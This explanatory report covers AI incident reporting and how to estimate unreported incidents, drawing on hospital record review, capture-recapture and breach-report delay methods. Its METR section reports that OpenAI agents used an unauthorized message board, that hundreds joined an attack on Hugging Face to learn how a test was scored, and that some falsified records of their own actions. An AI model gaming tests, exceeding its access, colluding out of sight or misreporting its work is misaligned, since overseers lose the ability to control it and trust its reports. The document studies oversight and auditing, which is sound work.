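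The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples or counts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had earlier found that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear.

The Forum also argues that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would share less if it did. Lawmakers can accept this and lose little if they make the duty depend on the event, whether or not the company has told its competitors. The Forum's view that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels is more self-serving. If regulators accepted it, they would hear about the most common failures only when companies chose to tell them.

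### Checking OpenAI's account

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at the company in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and what they could not examine.

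*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the attack had seemed to involve one or two agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal its answers. OpenAI was still investigating at the time and published its own report the same day, so it is unclear how much of this would have emerged without outsiders.

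The choice of transcripts mattered as much as their number. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search was more likely to find agents that attacked than agents that only talked. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. It concluded that the agents in its final set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

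No team could have read all this evidence in six days. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained 1.5 million words, which is plausible given their reported length, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to finish them. METR therefore relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the attackers' point of view, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied.

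In about 7% of the transcripts METR assessed, agents had falsified some record of their own actions. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but they mean that a company could pass on a false record in good faith.

METR could not answer other questions because it and OpenAI had agreed on a limited scope. That scope ended on July 13, although the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems afterward. METR could request data but not retrieve it directly, and it could not run the main model involved. It also did not assess how the behavior arose in training, whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI states in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. METR thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this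 was outside its scope.

OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Regulators could usefully attach a similar assurance to any redacted report they publish.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It was also "consciously aware" that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and acknowledges that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, but any investigator who depends on an invitation will feel the same pressure.

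### Boards with a legal right to investigate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate US transport accidents without being invited. It can subpoena evidence, but it has no regulatory authority, so it can't punish the companies it investigates. Wei and Heim add that it is insulated from politics and lets outside experts and the parties to an accident take part. Companies have a reason to cooperate because those that take part get access to information about what went wrong.

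The Cyber Safety Review Board lacked that insulation. It was an advisory body "loosely modeled" on the NTSB (Greene, 2025, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*), but it had no subpoena power. It began work in 2022 under an executive order, and CISA managed and funded it, according to MeriTalk. In January 2025, the new administration removed all its members with a short memo about "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a hack of US telecommunications companies. Four senators have asked for the board's return, according to SC Media's *Cyber Safety Review Board revival sought by senators*.

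A bill from Senator Ed Markey would give an AI investigation board a firmer legal basis. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the Senate would confirm the board's five members for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and employ its own engineers and forensic experts. It would examine near misses as well as attacks, without assigning legal fault.

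The board's scope might exclude important cases. It would review AI-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and it isn't clear that Hugging Face is either. The attack might qualify under another part of the bill, which covers weaknesses in the AI supply chain. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a separate proposal from November. Neither board exists yet. GovAI notes that Europe's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation.

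### Names, records or totals

Regulators can publish what they receive in at least three forms.

| Form of publication | What readers can do with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Named reports | Check a company's account against other evidence | Exposing unrepaired weaknesses or trade secrets |
| Records without names | Study causes and compare types of failure | Readers may still identify the developer |
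| Annual totals | See whether reviewed incidents rose or fell | Hiding a new or alarming case inside a number |

California will publish annual incident totals that don't identify the models involved (CalMatters, 2025). The totals will cover only incidents that the state's emergency agency has reviewed. The agency doesn't have to review reports from the public, so a victim's report could go unread and never be counted.

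If the first summary lists no incidents, that could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers decided nothing met the definition, or that the only reports came from the public and nobody reviewed them. California could narrow down the explanation without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many reports it received from developers and from the public, how many it reviewed, and how many it judged to meet the definition.

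The case for secrecy is strongest before a weakness is fixed, because a detailed report could help someone exploit it. Trade secrets can stay valuable after the fix. OpenAI kept some figures and details of the main model's training out of METR's report, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Companies may also write less candidly if they expect their reports to be published.

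Publishing reports lets people with different evidence compare accounts. Hugging Face published its own timeline, including the date it cut off the agents' access, and METR confirmed that date from OpenAI's transcripts. Researchers can't check details like this against annual totals. Public trust also suffers when, as Markey complained, people learn the important details "piecemeal".

A grace period before publication, like the one proposed for breach notices, would address the security objection better than permanent secrecy would. It would need a final date, because otherwise a company could keep a report secret by leaving the repair unfinished.

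### Did anyone fix it?

Those who report failures need to learn what happened as a result, or they may stop reporting, as some US railroads did. GovAI recommends that developers plan how to fix each failure, that someone check whether they carried out the plan, and that the lessons reach other companies. The Frontier Model Forum says that a government able to receive reports may still lack the staff to act on them.

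OpenAI's plan after the attack includes stronger network protections, regular automated security tests, monitoring of agents' reasoning and a centralized incident-response process. A regulator could give each promise a deadline and a test. A promise of "better monitoring" is hard to verify, but an inspector can stage a harmless breach and measure how long the alert takes.

Follow-up matters most when a failure has precursors. OpenAI says its agents were using unauthorized message boards in training in May, two months before the attack. It is unclear when the company learned this. If it knew by June, a regulator that had received a near-miss report could have asked whether the company had closed the channel. If OpenAI discovered the earlier message boards only after the attack, it first needed to fix its ability to detect them.

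### Passing reports between governments

From January 2027, one qualifying incident could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office. Overlapping requirements already make cybersecurity incident data hard to combine in the US. Wei and Heim cite a count of 22 federal agencies with at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate others.

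The reporting system for industrial accidents is a simpler model. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center gives people one place to report oil spills, railroad accidents and other emergencies, and forwards each report to the right agencies. An equivalent for AI would also help foreign governments. A well-known contact point would have made it clear where OpenAI should send its warning to Australia about the Medicare breach, though it would not have forced OpenAI to send it any sooner.

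California's law allows officials to share reports with the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It does not mention foreign regulators or explicitly include other states. In the Hugging Face case, officials in Brussels may therefore hold a report on a Californian company without California's agency ever having seen it.

Sharing reports can also weaken the protections that encourage companies to be candid. If a body that can't punish a company forwards its full report to one that can, the company will write its next report with the second body in mind. Agencies could avoid this by sharing only the facts needed to respond to an incident and leaving the company's analysis of its own mistakes with the original recipient.

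## How can missing reports be estimated?

A regulator can check and share the reports she receives, but she can't tell from them how many incidents went unreported. To estimate that number, she needs a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report. Hospital researchers have made such counts by reading patients' medical records, then compared the harm they found with the harm that staff reported.

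### What hospital records revealed

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm, using 795 records of patients at three large US hospitals in October 2004. The three were each hospital's voluntary reporting system, a computer search of the codes that hospitals assign at discharge, and a review of the records with the Global Trigger Tool. In this review, trained staff look for clues such as an abnormal lab result or a dose of an antidote. If they find one, they investigate whether treatment harmed the patient, and a physician checks their conclusion.

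| Method | Harmful events found | Share of all 393 events |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | 354 | 90% |
| Discharge codes | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

Staff reported four of the events, but none of the eight that ended in death. The hospitals had unusually strong safety programs, so neglect is unlikely to explain the gap. The definition of harm explains part of it, because it included unavoidable complications, while staff may think of reporting only mistakes. All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the Global Trigger Tool and helped pay for the study.

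The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found a smaller but still large gap in a national sample of 780 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2008 (*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, 2012). Reviewers screened the patients' records, and physicians examined the suspicious cases and identified 302 harmful events. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained each event. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them (14%), including only 2 of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability. The true capture rate may be somewhat higher, since the hospitals were answering two years later and some may have worried about liability.

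Hospital administrators thought that staff had not recognized 62% of all the events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. Reporting all of those would have raised the reporting rate only to 38%, so unclear definitions caused more of the missing reports than lapses did. The reports were also skewed, because staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter problems. A hospital that set its priorities from these reports would have given falls too much attention.

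HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, repeated the exercise for patients who left the hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the rest. The increase from 14% to 35% doesn't show that staff were reporting more, because the new figure also includes events that hospitals found through other systems, such as their own record reviews.

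A legal duty to report did not eliminate underreporting either. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside authorities, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five. The sample is small, but the hospitals had already recorded these events.

### Auditing agents' logs

An AI regulator could use the same method on the logs of agents' work. Suppose a developer's agents complete 1,000,000 runs in a year. Auditors pick 2,000 at random, read the logs and find six incidents:

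6 ÷ 2,000 × 1,000,000 = 3,000 incidents

An estimate based on six cases is rough, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,100 to 6,500. If the developer reported 600 incidents from those runs, it reported about one in five, but the true share could be from 9% to 55%. To estimate the total to within about 20%, the auditors would need to find around 100 incidents, which would mean reviewing about 33,000 runs. Even if they found no incidents in 2,000 runs, the full million could still contain up to about 1,500.

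Auditors could save time by reading a larger share of the runs that look suspicious. Suppose an automated monitor flags 10,000 of the million runs. The auditors read 1,000 flagged runs and find 200 incidents, then read 1,000 unflagged runs and find one.

| | Runs | Incidents in 1,000 sampled runs | Estimated incidents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 | About 1,750 to 2,250 |
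| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1 | 990 | About 25 to 5,500 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged runs, but they should still be sampled because they may contain a third of the incidents. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began with a scan that flagged 9.2 million. A random sample of the other 472 million would help show how much the scan missed.

For each incident they find, auditors should also check whether the developer reported it, as HHS OIG did to measure hospitals' reporting. This avoids a problem with dividing 600 by 3,000: the developer may have counted 50 runs with the same fault as one incident, while the auditors counted them separately.

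### Who reads the logs, and who chooses them?

Auditors make mistakes, and false alarms distort the estimate most when incidents are rare. Suppose the auditors catch 80% of real incidents but wrongly flag one in 1,000 harmless runs. About two of their six findings would then be false. Because the auditors miss 20% of real incidents, the other four findings would represent five real incidents, and the estimate would fall from 3,000 to 2,500. If they wrongly flagged three in 1,000 harmless runs, they would average six findings even if there were no incidents.

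Regulators therefore need to measure the auditors' error rates. At one of the three hospitals, Classen and colleagues had a physician-led team examine everything known about each patient. The Global Trigger Tool identified 94.9% of the patients the team found had been harmed, and flagged none the team found unharmed. AHRQ PSNet, a federal patient-safety website, also rates agreement between the tool's reviewers as excellent. Reviewers of agents' logs have no method with a similar record. A regulator could test the reviewers by having a second team reread some of the logs, or by hiding simulated incidents among the real runs.

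Privacy is a harder problem, since logs can contain customers' messages, passwords and trade secrets. Classen and colleagues removed patients' identities from their data and agreed not to name the hospitals. Auditors of AI logs could work on the developer's premises and take away only the type, date and severity of each incident. Some customers may still refuse access. If auditors can't see 30% of runs, the estimate covers only the other 70%, which may involve less sensitive work and fail in different ways. The audit should at least publish the share of runs it excluded.

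How the sample is chosen matters as much as how the records are read. HHS OIG sampled patients from a list of nearly a million Medicare beneficiaries, so no hospital could leave out an embarrassing case. It dropped five patients because their hospitals were under investigation. Dropping five hardly affects a sample of 785, but a larger exclusion of this kind could remove the worst cases.

The developer of an AI agent usually holds the only list of its runs. The regulator could require the developer to number every run and hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of the list before the auditors choose their random numbers. The developer then couldn't remove a run after learning the auditors had picked it. Auditors could check that the list was complete in the first place by comparing it with records the developer keeps for other reasons, such as customers' bills.

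### Estimating from two incomplete lists

When nobody can audit the logs, a regulator may still have two incomplete lists of incidents, such as developers' reports and public complaints. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between the lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If 30% of the later catch have marks, they probably marked about 30% of the fish in the lake.

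Suppose developers reported 60 incidents, the public reported 40, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers reported 30% of the incidents that the public knew about. If they reported 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. The Chapman formula adjusts this for small samples, where the simple calculation tends to come out too high. With n1 and n2 as the lengths of the lists and m as the overlap:

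total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = (61 × 41 ÷ 13) − 1 ≈ 191

The two lists contain 88 different incidents out of an estimated total of about 191, so about 103 are missing from both. The 95% confidence interval for the total is roughly 117 to 265.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Famous incidents break this assumption because everybody reports them. In the next example, the true number of incidents is 200, and the lists are as long as before.

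| | Famous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Reported by developers | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Reported by the public | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Expected on both lists | 19.2 | 2.8 | 22 |

The larger overlap lowers the estimate to 108, little more than half the true number. Analysts could improve the estimate by treating famous and obscure incidents separately, but two or three overlapping obscure cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The method would work especially badly with two databases that draw on the same news coverage.

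Lists that specialize in different kinds of incident cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. In the hospital study, the numbers of events found by the three methods add up to exactly 393, the study's total. Either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers credited each event to only one method. If record review and discharge codes had no events in common, the formula would give 12,779 harmful events, or about 16 for every patient.

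Analysts also have to recognize when two reports describe the same incident. If they miss 3 of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 191 to 249. Bisogni and colleagues avoided this problem when they estimated hidden data breaches by comparing states with different laws. Their method would be hard to use for AI incidents because only a few states have AI incident laws, and those laws use the same definitions.

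A random audit makes the best second list because how well known an incident is does not affect whether auditors pick the run in which it happened. Even a small audit could show whether an estimate from two ordinary lists is badly wrong.

### Correcting for late reports

Recent counts are also too low because some reports haven't arrived yet. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency*, using breach reports from California, Delaware, Indiana, Maine, Montana, North Dakota, Oregon and Washington. The attorneys general of these states publish the dates of both the breach and the report. The researchers excluded breaches from before companies had to notify the attorney general, and compared states only on breaches that affected similar numbers of residents.

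The method comes from insurance, where companies must set aside money for accidents that have happened but not yet led to a claim. Analysts make a table with a row for each quarter in which breaches occurred and a column for each quarter of delay. The older rows are nearly complete and show how long reports usually take to arrive. Analysts fill the gaps in the newer rows by assuming that the remaining reports will follow a similar pattern.

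The standard version of this method assumes that delays stay the same over time, but Avanzi and colleagues found that they had changed. Companies reported more than 30% of 2017 breaches in the quarter they occurred, but less than 15% of 2021 breaches. If companies report 30 breaches in the quarter they occurred, the estimated total is about 100 under the 2017 pattern and about 200 under the 2021 pattern. The researchers therefore used a model in which delays can vary over time and with the size of the breach.

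The corrected counts were fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterward in all eight states. The raw counts fell after 2020, which could have suggested that security was improving.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean there were more attacks. When hackers break into a supplier, each client whose data they take may have to file its own report, as happened after a 2017 breach at the travel company Sabre. Most of the states don't publish when companies discovered their breaches, so Avanzi and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had become slower to detect them or slower to disclose them.

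The method also corrects only for late reports. It assumes that the share of breaches companies eventually report stays constant. If that share had fallen, the corrected count would also have been too low.

AI regulators could apply the same idea if every report gave the date of the event. Anthropic found one of its break-ins about eight months after it happened, so a total published in between would have left it out. Annual summaries should therefore revise the totals for earlier years. Estimating the delays takes many reports. A handful of critical safety incidents a year won't be enough, but counts of near misses might be.

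### Dividing by the amount of use

Even a complete count of incidents must be divided by usage before developers can be compared. A developer with 30 incidents in 10 million agent hours has three per million hours, which is a worse rate than the one per million of a developer with 50 incidents in 50 million hours. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals, about 2.0 to 4.3 and 0.7 to 1.3, don't overlap.

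The rate of incidents can follow a different trend from the raw count. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that the monthly number of incidents was roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the number per million miles declined. The paper attributes this to growth in driving. The decline was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but testing for it required mileage data.

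Developers could supply several measures of use, and each suits different failures.

| Measure | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | Failures to complete a task safely | A run can last a minute or several days |
| Agent hours | Comparing short tasks with long ones | A faster agent does more in an hour |
| Actions with tools, such as web requests | Agents that exceed their permissions | Risky and trivial actions count equally |
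| Weekly users or conversations | Harmful advice | Heavy and light users count equally |
| Test runs | Escapes from test environments | Leaves out use by the public |

Hospitals face a similar choice between measuring harm per admission and per patient day. Classen and colleagues reported 49 harmful events per 100 admissions and 91 per 1,000 patient days. Patients who were harmed stayed an average of 7.7 days, compared with 3.5 for the others. A long stay gives more opportunities for harm, but harm can also prolong a stay, so dividing by days may hide some of the harm. Dividing incidents by agent hours could have the same flaw if agents that go wrong also run longer.

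Developers should also break the figures down by type of use, because a change in the mix of uses can make the totals misleading. In a hypothetical case, total use stays at 10 million hours, but customers give agents more unsupervised work.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9 incidents in 9 million hours (1 per million) | 4 in 5 million (0.8 per million) |
| Unsupervised | 10 in 1 million (10 per million) | 40 in 5 million (8 per million) |
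| All use | 19 in 10 million (1.9 per million) | 44 in 10 million (4.4 per million) |

Both kinds of work became 20% safer per hour, yet the overall incident rate more than doubled. That rate is still worth knowing because the public faced more incidents, but a regulator who saw only that rate might blame the agents for a change in how people used them.

A developer could also improve its rate by adding millions of trivial runs to the denominator. Fixed definitions would make this harder, and auditors could check the totals while checking the list of runs.

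### Making omissions risky

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, describe incident reporting as passive monitoring, in which the regulator waits for others to send information. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they recommend that mandatory reporting start with narrowly defined, severe events. Random audits would complement this approach because they could measure less serious failures without requiring a report on each one.

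Audits can also support penalties for omitting incidents, but they are much better at detecting widespread omission than a single hidden incident. In the example above, the developer reported 600 of about 3,000 incidents and omitted about 2,400. A random sample of 2,000 runs has a 99% chance of including at least one of the omitted incidents. If the developer had hidden only one, the chance of including it would be 0.2%.

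The penalty for a missing report should depend on what the developer knew. If its monitor raised an alert and somebody closed the case without reporting it, the regulator has evidence of deliberate omission. If nobody noticed the incident, a fine would punish the developer for not reporting something it didn't know about. It would make more sense to require the developer to improve its monitoring, and to penalize it if it didn't comply.

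Regulators need records from outside the developer to catch a single serious omission. They could compare developers' reports with those from victims, security researchers, outside testers and insurers, and ask about any event the developer left out. Health officials have found large gaps in self-reported data on events that should have been hard to miss. A 2023 review listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that home health agencies had failed to report over half of the falls that put Medicare patients in the hospital with major injuries.

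Cross-checks will usually overstate how complete developers' reporting is, because companies are more willing to disclose what outsiders already suspect, as the research on cyberattacks suggested. If developers reported 80% of the incidents that victims reported, they probably reported a smaller share of the incidents that only developers could see.

### Events that nobody logged

Classen and colleagues say their count is probably a minimum, because record review can't find harm that nobody wrote down. They note that researchers who watch care as it happens find more harm than those who read the records later.

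Log audits also miss some incidents. An agent may act in a system that keeps no logs, or the developer may delete the logs before anyone checks them. People also run downloadable models on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor use. Even with complete logs, auditors can't tell whether a user acted on a model's dangerous advice.

Capture-recapture estimates how many incidents are missing from both of two lists by chance, but it leaves out incidents that could not have appeared on either. Regulators can only reduce these omissions in advance, by requiring developers to keep logs and by staging harmless incidents to check that the logs record them.
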